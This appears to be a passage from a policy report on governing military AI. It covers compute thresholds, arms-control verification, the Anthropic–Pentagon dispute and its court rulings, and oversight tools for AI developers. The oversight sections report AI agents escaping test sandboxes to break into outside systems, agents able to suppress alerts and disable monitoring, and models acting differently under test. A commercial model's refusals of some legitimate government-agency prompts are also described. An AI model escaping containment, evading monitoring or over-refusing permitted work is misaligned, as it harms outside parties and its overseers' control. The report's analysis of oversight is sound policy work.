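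A rough calculation shows how far military target-recognition models fall below the usual training thresholds. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked, set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. No reliable public figure exists for a military target-recognition model, so this estimate assumes values typical of small commercial image-recognition programs. Suppose the model needs 30 billion operations to analyse one image and three times as many to train on it. Training on 100,000 images, 300 times each, would then take about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ operations, or roughly one 37-millionth of the threshold.

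3 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 100,000 × 300 ≈ 2.7 × 10¹⁸ operations

The threshold in the executive order is about 37 million times higher than the estimate for the drone's software. The European Union's threshold for its strictest rules on general-purpose models, 10²⁵ operations, is almost 4 million times higher. Even if the estimate is a thousand times too low, the software falls far below both thresholds. A limit low enough to include it would also cover ordinary image software in hospitals, factories and universities.

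Good data may matter more than computing power for autonomous weapons. Gupta and Reddie describe Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training software to find radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers. They would replace fixed compute thresholds with tests of what a system can do, such as recognising targets in poor conditions. Such tests measure danger better, but compliance would still be hard to check between rival states, because an army would have to let others test its model and then prove that it used the same one in its weapons.

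Fujimoto and Benz propose compute limits only for military AI, with tamper-resistant monitoring in the participating countries. Their proposal assumes that computing power is more closely linked to specific risks in military AI than in AI generally. They call this a hypothesis and recommend research to test it. The link is more plausible for planning software or cyber agents built on large models than for drones.

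Even for large models, a limit on military AI training could miss the most important cases. Inspectors who counted only the Pentagon's chips would not have found the training run for Claude, the commercial model used in Maven. They would also have to monitor commercial data centres, which amounts to supervising AI developers.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention both ban a whole class of weapons, but only the chemical convention has inspectors.

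The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires states to declare their weapons and the industrial sites that handle listed chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit declared sites, and they confirmed the destruction of the last declared stockpile in 2023. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection of another member, though none has done so. Syria joined in 2013, but OPCW investigators later found that its forces had used sarin and chlorine after that date. They could establish this because chemical attacks leave traces in soil, metal and victims' bodies.

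The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975. Members exchange information every year, but nobody checks it. The Soviet Union joined and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, which Russia acknowledged in 1992. Negotiators spent years on an inspection protocol before the United States rejected their draft in 2001. Fujimoto and Benz say countries failed to agree on inspections because many governments and companies were involved, research skills had spread worldwide, and the same research serves medicine and weapons. They expect military AI to be harder still, because software is intangible and changes quickly.

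Autonomous weapons are developed under conditions similar to those for biological weapons, since ordinary companies have the skills and the software has civilian uses. Their use is somewhat closer to that of chemical weapons, because investigators can examine an attack afterwards. But traces of sarin are evidence of a banned weapon, while drone fragments may be consistent with either a lawful or an unlawful attack. This is a good reason for states to keep sealed records as evidence instead of relying on what survives the explosion.

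### Whether a rule without inspectors is worth having

Altmann argues against unverified bans because a state that secretly keeps a banned weapon could defeat one that gave it up. Honest states fear this, so they have a reason to cheat too. The United States has particular trouble with such treaties because two-thirds of the Senate must approve them, and doubts about verification helped defeat the nuclear test ban there in 1999. Altmann adds that some opponents of arms control have used alleged verification problems as a pretext to avoid arguing against it openly.

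Imperfect verification can still discourage cheating. For illustration, suppose a government would gain 10 from a secret violation and lose 40 if caught. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below 25%. But a state that is already fighting a major war under sanctions may have little left to lose. If it would lose only 10, even certain detection would barely deter it.

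The danger also depends on how much a violator gains. Unlike a handful of hidden nuclear missiles, a handful of hidden autonomous drones could not change the outcome of a war. But an army with a million piloted drones might make most of them autonomous with a single software update. That possibility is the best argument against relying on an unverified ban.

This argument is much weaker against rules that protect civilians. A state that obeys a ban on weapons triggered by the presence of people gives up little that would decide a war, even if its enemy cheats. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets, blinding lasers and weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, although none of these bans has a procedure for checking compliance. All three are probably easy cases, though.

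A rule without international inspectors can also work through national law. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions require members to punish violations and report on the weapons they are destroying. Gubrud and Altmann describe the campaign groups' monitoring project as, in effect, the independent verification system for both treaties. Its researchers can document a mine that somebody stepped on, but software would be much harder to document. They would probably depend on whistleblowers, and Gubrud and Altmann would make soldiers and citizens responsible for reporting violations.

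Buyers have more power than campaigners to demand evidence. The Future Society's *Buyer Beware* (2026) describes a proposal for African governments to set common conditions for suppliers of AI-enabled weapons. Suppliers would have to declare autonomous functions, give access to test evidence and report incidents. Regional experts would check the weapons at delivery and after updates, and a buyer could suspend or cancel the contract if the supplier's claims proved false. This handles software updates better than occasional inspections do, because the buyer has the weapon and can make each update conditional on a new check.

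The market is large enough for such conditions to matter. The African Union and nineteen African countries acquired 167 drone systems with autonomous features between 2000 and 2024, according to a count cited by The Future Society, though some may not be AI-enabled weapons. But buyers with few alternative suppliers have little bargaining power, and Türkiye, one of the exporters, has already rejected any duty to share source code. Contract conditions also do not restrain a country that builds its own drones.

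Exporting governments could also set conditions. iPRAW's *LAWS and Export Control Regimes* (2020), from an international panel of scientists, links human control to export rules for autonomous weapons and their components. Controls on complete weapons seem more practical than controls on parts, because the computer and camera in a small drone are ordinary commercial products.

Stigma puts some pressure on states to comply, but the recent departures from the landmine treaty show that it may count for little once a government fears invasion. Governments could still reasonably accept a ban on weapons that target people, even if nobody could verify compliance. A small country facing a larger army would take a much greater risk if it gave up autonomous anti-tank drones in exchange for a promise it couldn't check.

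## Limits that AI companies place on military use

Companies that sell AI models to armed forces can set their own limits on how the buyer uses them. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its model, Claude, for two purposes, and the Pentagon blacklisted the company. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results. The dispute is the best public evidence of how effective a seller's limits are.

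### Three ways to limit use

A usage policy is a developer's list of what customers may do with its models. The developer can change the policy at any time and usually enforces it by monitoring for violations and closing accounts. This enforcement works for ordinary customers, whose requests pass through the developer's servers, but works badly for armed forces, which run models on networks the developer cannot monitor.

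A contract term is a promise by one customer. It is harder to change because both sides have to agree, and a company that learns of a breach can go to court. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, describes the limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude as purely contractual. The Pentagon's suppliers had agreed to a special version of Anthropic's usage policy, but Anthropic could not enforce it technically or read the Pentagon's prompts.

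A developer can also train a model to refuse certain requests. A trained refusal needs no inspector and works on a classified network. But the model has to recognise a forbidden use from the text it is given, so it can refuse legitimate requests or help with forbidden ones. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, was using the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A model could also miss a forbidden use if a planner who wants a drone to attack trucks by itself asks only for software that recognises trucks and gets the firing command written elsewhere.

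Commercial Claude has another safeguard, separate software that monitors for harmful use in real time and can sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, the version for national-security customers, this software can only record risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see.

### What the companies' rules allow

Several leading American developers have loosened their military rules since 2024, and Google's change was the most discussed. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, the programme that led to the Maven Smart System, Google promised not to build weapons and not to build surveillance tools that violated international norms. It dropped both promises in February 2025. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, argued at the time that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments that share their values. Google now promises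 human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. Its new principles describe how it will judge a project, but they no longer list weapons as something it will refuse to build.

| Developer | Public rule on military use | Change or exception |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General policy forbids using Claude to make weapons | Separate, looser terms for the Pentagon, with two uses still refused |
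| OpenAI | Forbids using its services to develop or use weapons | Dropped a wider ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024 |
| Google | No specific ban on weapons in its AI principles | Removed its 2018 pledge in February 2025 |
| xAI | 2025 policy forbids developing weapons of mass destruction, but not military use as such | None needed for ordinary military work |
| Meta | Licence for its Llama models forbids military use and espionage | Allowed US national-security agencies and their contractors in November 2024 |

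These rules apply to the general public, and an agreement with an armed force can replace them. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. A reader of only the company's published policy would not have guessed this. In July 2025 the Pentagon had agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but the public has not seen most of the terms.

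Meta's rule was the hardest to enforce, because anyone could download the Llama models and run them privately. In 2024, researchers linked to the Chinese army described a military tool they had built on an older Llama model. Meta said this broke its rules, but it had no way to take the model back.

### From negotiation to blacklisting

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the company received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. A dispute began in autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

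Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the two refusals. He thought Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible. For example, government agencies have bought Americans' location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. An analyst can use such data to follow only a few people, but a model could assemble profiles of millions.

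Neither limit covered decision support, such as proposing targets for an officer to approve.

According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. The dispute was therefore mostly about who would decide how Claude could be used in future. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

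Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits or declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might let someone sabotage military systems. Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept.

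On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred companies that do business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. In a leaked memorandum to staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" reportedly included in that deal as "safety theater". Amodei was criticising a competitor, and his memorandum does not establish what the deal protects.

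The war with Iran began the next day. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* relays reporting that the Pentagon kept using Claude in its bombing campaign. On 2 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, signed the memorandum that called the company an unacceptable threat to national security. On 4 March he wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a new contract.

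### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth had signed two designations on 3 March, each under a different law. Section 3252 of Title 10 lets the defense secretary exclude risky suppliers from sensitive military systems. Section 4713 of Title 41, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets agencies exclude suppliers from their contracts. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company challenging an exclusion under the 2018 act must petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days. Anthropic therefore sued twice on 9 March, in Washington and in San Francisco.

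On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction that temporarily blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under section 3252. She left the Pentagon free to switch lawfully to another supplier. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. It weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

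Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin read this as covering hidden attacks, such as malicious code, and not a supplier who openly insists on a contract term. The government's argument had also changed. In mid-March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. He dropped that claim a week later, after Anthropic had given evidence that it could not reach a deployed model. The government then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version, but Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to deploy it.

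She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth Amendment by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that Hegseth's order to contractors had no legal basis. But Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump's directive exceeded the president's constitutional powers.

The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined him, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that Section 4713 refers to "any person" instead of an adversary, and includes the risk that this person will "otherwise manipulate"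 the product. The majority took "manipulate" to mean arrange, operate or control, which includes training a model to refuse some tasks. Anthropic's motives therefore did not matter, though Katsas and Rao said they had no reason to doubt that its intentions were noble.

Henderson thought section 4713 also requires malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Whitford's *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* (2026) reported that she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

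| Issue | Lin, section 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | An adversary acting covertly | Any person, whatever the motive |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Claude's refusals at a civilian agency | A problem with the commercial version that Anthropic helped to fix | Evidence that Claude might refuse to work at a critical moment |
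| Skipped procedures | Serious errors | Harmless, because they would not have changed the decision |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The two statutes explain the first row of the table but not the second, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other law. The same official signed both designations on the same day after the same dispute, and the courts disagreed about why. Lin had the better evidence on this point. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had increased when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press, and he was still trying to close a deal with the company after the designation. The majority is right that the refusal of the contract term started the dispute, but that does not explain why Hegseth went so much further than changing suppliers.

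Under the majority's reading of "manipulate", the Pentagon could also describe almost any leading AI developer as a supply-chain risk, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. In its petition for a rehearing, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argued that the law now "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Anthropic is arguing its own case, but nothing in the majority's reasoning, as reported, seems to rule this out. The reading gives developers that want military customers a reason to train fewer refusals into their models and rely on contract terms, which they can hardly enforce.

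For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Those contractors may still use it for other customers, and civilian agencies may still buy it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, preferably by all the court's judges. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, however, and appeals courts grant few such requests.

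### Whether a company should be able to refuse a lawful use

The courts were deciding what two procurement laws allow, so they did not have to decide whether a private company should be able to stop an elected government from using its product lawfully. People on both sides of that question tend to confuse four arguments, about reliability, democratic authority, operational certainty and the freedom to refuse a sale.

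Developers know a good deal about how their models fail. Amodei told the Pentagon in January that his proposed limits came from this knowledge and not from second-guessing the military's expertise. If a developer warns that its model is unreliable for some uses, a sensible buyer doesn't insist on a contract for any lawful use.

The Pentagon could reply that a warning would be enough. It tests models itself, and under Directive 3000.09 senior officials would have to review most weapons that Claude could operate autonomously. It also knows things about the battlefield that Anthropic doesn't. This reply is fair, but a company that expects its product to kill the wrong people has a reason to do more than warn the customer. The reliability argument would no longer apply if a later model were good enough. It also gives little support to the refusal on surveillance. Amodei worried that Claude might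 collect more about Americans than its user intended, but on his argument a model that surveilled them without mistakes would still be a danger.

**Democratic authority.** Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. People who sympathise with Anthropic's two limits might object to a different limit set by another company. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to activate his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. His decision affected a battle, although no voter in Ukraine or the United States had given him that role.

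The weak point is the word "lawful", because the executive's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful, often in secret, and a court may not hear about it for years. Where the law lags behind the technology, as Amodei believes it does on surveillance, many uses are lawful only because Congress has not yet considered them. Congress is also elected, and it had not passed a law requiring Anthropic to supply Claude for these uses. Democratic authority is a good reason for a company to obey the law, including laws it dislikes, but a weaker reason to sign whatever contract an official proposes.

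The Justice Department argued that the restrictions left the Pentagon uncertain about how it could use Claude and might disable systems in the middle of an operation, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting*. Judge Katsas took this concern seriously and wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). For example, if software built on Claude were coordinating a base's defence against drones, and Claude classified an instruction as autonomous warfare and refused it, soldiers could die before someone rewrote the prompt.

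That argument is strong against refusals the buyer cannot predict, but much weaker against a contract term, which commanders can read months in advance and which does not itself stop a machine from working. Michael described a case in between, saying that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. If his account is accurate, the military was right to reject this arrangement, because commanders cannot plan around a phone call to a supplier. But the arrangement would have allowed exceptions, and without it the rule would have been stricter and clearer.

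There is little evidence about a second incident, in which an unnamed Anthropic executive asked another contractor about Claude's use in a particular operation. The D.C. Circuit majority treated the question as a claim that the operation would violate Anthropic's terms. Lin found no evidence showing whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

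**Freedom to refuse a sale.** Companies often turn down customers, and a contractor that builds barracks may decline to build a prison. Anthropic did more than most companies would by repeatedly offering to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Lin said in March that if the Pentagon had real concerns, it "could just stop using Claude".

A company's freedom to decline an order is less absolute if its product is essential and nobody else makes it. The Defense Production Act exists partly for such cases, since a country under attack could hardly let its only ammunition factory refuse to supply it. Hegseth threatened to use the act, but he also said he had plenty of other vendors, which makes it hard to argue that Claude was indispensable. He also could not consistently claim that Claude was both essential to national security and a threat to it.

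These arguments support a fairly narrow freedom. A company should be able to refuse a use openly and in advance, but it should not hide restrictions in the model or keep a right to intervene during an operation. If a company refuses, the government should be able to take its business elsewhere but should not try to ruin the company. An open refusal leaves the military's authority over its operations intact, because the military can still carry out the lawful use with another company's software.

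### What a refusal achieves when rivals will sell

The same reasoning makes company limits weak as oversight. If a company's refusal is acceptable because the Pentagon can buy elsewhere, it doesn't stop the Pentagon from doing what the company won't help with.

A buyer's chance of finding a developer that will allow a dangerous use rises quickly with the number of suppliers. Suppose, for example, that each developer has an 80% chance of refusing and that they decide independently. With one supplier, the buyer has a 20% chance of succeeding. With four, the chance that all refuse is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so the buyer succeeds 59% of the time. With ten, it succeeds 89% of the time. Real developers don't decide independently, and competition raises the buyer's chances further because a developer that agrees gets the business of those that refuse.

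Refusing was expensive for Anthropic, as other developers have probably noticed. Anthropic told the court that if the government's measures stood in full, it would lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and multiple billions of dollars in 2026. One partner had already replaced Claude with a rival's model in work for the Food and Drug Administration that was unrelated to weapons.

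Armed forces may also deliberately make it easier to switch AI suppliers. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, argue that a state should keep control of the rules, records and final approvals in its own software and treat commercial models as replaceable parts. Their test is whether a mission can continue if a supplier changes its policy or withdraws. They have not built or tested such a system, but the advice is sensible for a government that worries about depending on one company. An army that followed it could also replace a supplier that objected to a use on ethical grounds, so the supplier's limits would do little to constrain it.

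Even while a limit is in force, the company may not know whether the customer respects it. Gubrud and Altmann designed their sealed records to show afterwards whether a person had ordered an attack, but Anthropic had no comparable evidence under its contract with the Pentagon. If an officer had connected Claude to a swarm of drones on a classified network, Anthropic would probably have learned about it from press reports.

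The limits also did not cover decision support, the use with the most evidence of danger. Claude reportedly suggested targets in the Iran war, which broke neither of Anthropic's two rules as long as people approved the strikes. Even if Claude had suggested the school in Minab, which nobody has shown, this would still have complied with the company's policy. A limit on decision support, such as a minimum time for reviewing each target, would have addressed the danger more directly, though Anthropic could not have checked compliance with that either.

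Refusals have some effect. Replacing a model takes months, and the Pentagon gave itself until 30 September to finish removing Claude. The dispute also revealed a demand that officials could otherwise have settled privately with each supplier, and created a public court record. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, which suggests that a company that accepts every lawful use may have trouble with its own staff.

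A joint refusal by all the leading developers would be much harder to get around. It would also be fragile, because any developer could win a large contract by leaving, and competition law may restrict such agreements between rivals. The Pentagon could still download an open model and train it not to refuse. That model might be less capable than Claude, but it would be far more capable than the software that apparently chose a gas station in Zaporizhzhia as a target.

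## How public oversight of AI developers can be structured

When Anthropic refused two military uses of Claude, the Pentagon could turn to other developers. If a law applies to every developer in a country, a buyer can't avoid it by switching to another supplier there. Most such laws and proposals cover how companies train, test and release models, and let the companies set their own usage policies. They still matter for military AI because armed forces buy versions of the same models, with any faults those models have.

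In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had also entered the real systems of outside organisations from tests that were meant to be sealed off. These incidents are a good test case for any oversight proposal because they happened while the companies were still testing their models, before most product rules apply.

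### Disclosure and incident reporting

The simplest form of oversight is to make developers report what they are doing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires certain developers to publish their safety frameworks, report specified critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The law covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of the duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but SB 53 gives no one the power to stop a release.

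New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. It sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

Reporting costs governments little, because companies write the reports and governments only need enough staff to read them. But officials learn only what a company has noticed and decided to report. What they learn also depends heavily on how the law defines an incident. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, and nobody has reported any injuries from the attack on Hugging Face. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception shows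 a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the attack met neither condition. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked experts to consider adding loss-of-control incidents such as this one to the definition, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*.

A broader definition could help prevent another attack, though it would not have prevented this one. If agents at one company find a way out of a test environment, an agency that receives the report can warn other companies that may be using the same kind of environment.

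### Independent audits

An auditor checks whether what a company says about itself is true. Companies listed on a stock exchange already pay outside accountants to do this, but the arrangement can fail. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and another $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed the next year. Congress then barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and set up a public board to inspect auditors.

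California began to regulate AI auditors in September 2026, when few existed. AB 1405 creates a state registry, and from 2029 only registered auditors may check the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company within the previous 12 months. SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of "independent verification organizations", which the state will designate for their expertise in assessing AI risks. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, allows a developer to pay such an organisation at market rates if the payment does not depend on the result.

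Neither law requires developers to have an audit, but Illinois's SB 315 does from 2028. The leading American developers promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement they signed in September 2026.

The main incentive California offers developers is legal. If somebody sues over harm from an AI model, an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to an April 2025 description by the law firm Pillsbury, an early version of the bill would have given certified developers legal protection. The enacted version is better, because a certificate that protected a company from lawsuits would be worth a lot of money, so developers would look for the organisation most willing to grant it.

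Developers can still look for a lenient auditor under the enacted version, though they have less to gain. Pollution auditing provides good evidence on how to prevent this. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Rechecking an AI audit is harder than remeasuring smoke from a chimney, but a state could easily copy the random assignment and the central fund.

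An audit also depends on the standard the auditor applies. California defines a covered audit as a check of what a company needs to comply with state law. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish and follow their own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

A reviewer with no legal power can sometimes get a company to correct its claims, at least when the company has invited the review. In 2026 the nonprofit METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report's argument that catastrophic risk from automated AI research was low. METR (2026) published its original review and an update that anticipated changes to the report, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version along those lines.

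### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside the company while it is developing a model. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert attempts to undermine their developers, argues for this arrangement in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside testers have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier, and that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing is clearly right.

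Continuous access matters because auditors who visit only occasionally can miss short-lived faults. Suppose a test environment has a dangerous fault for three weeks, and an auditor visits for two weeks at a random time of year. The visit overlaps with the fault only if it starts within a particular five-week window, a chance of about 5 in 52, or 10%. Auditors can improve their chances by reading old logs, but the logs may be incomplete. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, notes that OpenAI itself reported finding internal agents that could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

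Nuclear power is the best precedent for public oversight of AI developers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every operating American plant. These government employees work on site every day and can enter the control room and read the records without asking the owner each time. The owners pay for most of the commission's work through fees, but the commission sets the fees and chooses the inspectors. If the inspectors find something dangerous, the commission can order the plant to shut down.

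AI evaluators are in a much weaker position. Anthropic and OpenAI promised them "employee-like" access in September 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said that it had begun to give a team from METR such access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture.

OpenAI named its four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo will have six people at the company for four months to study whether models try to undermine their own controls and whether anyone would notice. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement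 with four firms*, Goodfire will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers, which makes it closer to a contractor than an overseer.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI restricts the assessors to certain claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information for security, feasibility or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to do so just because the information is unfavourable. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who runs an AI safety research group, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist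 yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet the promise that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September. That is correct on the published terms, under which assessors can speak only to approved staff and cannot read the company's messages. Most employees would have trouble doing their jobs under those restrictions.

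Apollo's most valuable right is to report publicly what it could not check. If it learns something only from conversations with employees, it may not publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it, but it can report that OpenAI refused to do so. Readers can then at least tell whether an investigation found no problems or was left unfinished. No evaluator has announced any power, other than publicity, to delay a training run or release.

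Funding is also unsettled. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, while the nonprofits it is talking to would use their own money. Accenture also has a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a rule much like the one imposed on American accountants after Enron.

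### Licences before training or release

Licensing requires a company to convince a regulator before it proceeds, whereas reporting and audit rules let it carry on until somebody finds a problem. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to take the licence away.

Regulators could require the licence before release or before training. A release licence would let them test a finished model, as drug regulators examine the trials of a finished drug. But it would not have covered every model in the Hugging Face attack, because one was unreleased. Before training there is no model to test, so regulators would have to judge the company's plans, its security and the behaviour of its earlier models. They could also attach conditions, such as having outside engineers try to escape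 the test environment before the company puts any agent with hacking skills in it.

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires such a licence. The European Commission comes closest to having the powers of a licensing authority, although it mostly uses them after a model reaches the market. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. It can also fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer whose model passes 10²⁵ training operations must notify the Commission within two weeks. These powers are much stronger than California's, but they are less certain to apply to a model that a company only uses internally. China requires providers of many public AI services to pass a security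 assessment and register before launch, but that process focuses heavily on political content.

California is considering a narrower power. In his order, Newsom asked experts whether the law should require a "kill switch" for frontier models (the most capable ones), with an outside organisation regularly checking that it works. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* notes that the order does not require one. Recommendations on this, and on placing independent verifiers inside the companies, were due on 16 November 2026. A kill switch is useful only once someone knows there is a reason to use it. The attack on Hugging Face went on for a weekend, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), so faster detection would have mattered at least as much as a kill switch.

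A cautious licensing regulator can delay a harmless model for months, and one with poor tests can approve a dangerous model and give customers false confidence in it. Applicants' fees would probably fund the licensing system, as they fund much of American nuclear and drug regulation.

### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, which gives it a reason to be careful beforehand. Courts can also force a company to hand over internal documents that evaluators who rely on its voluntary cooperation would not see.

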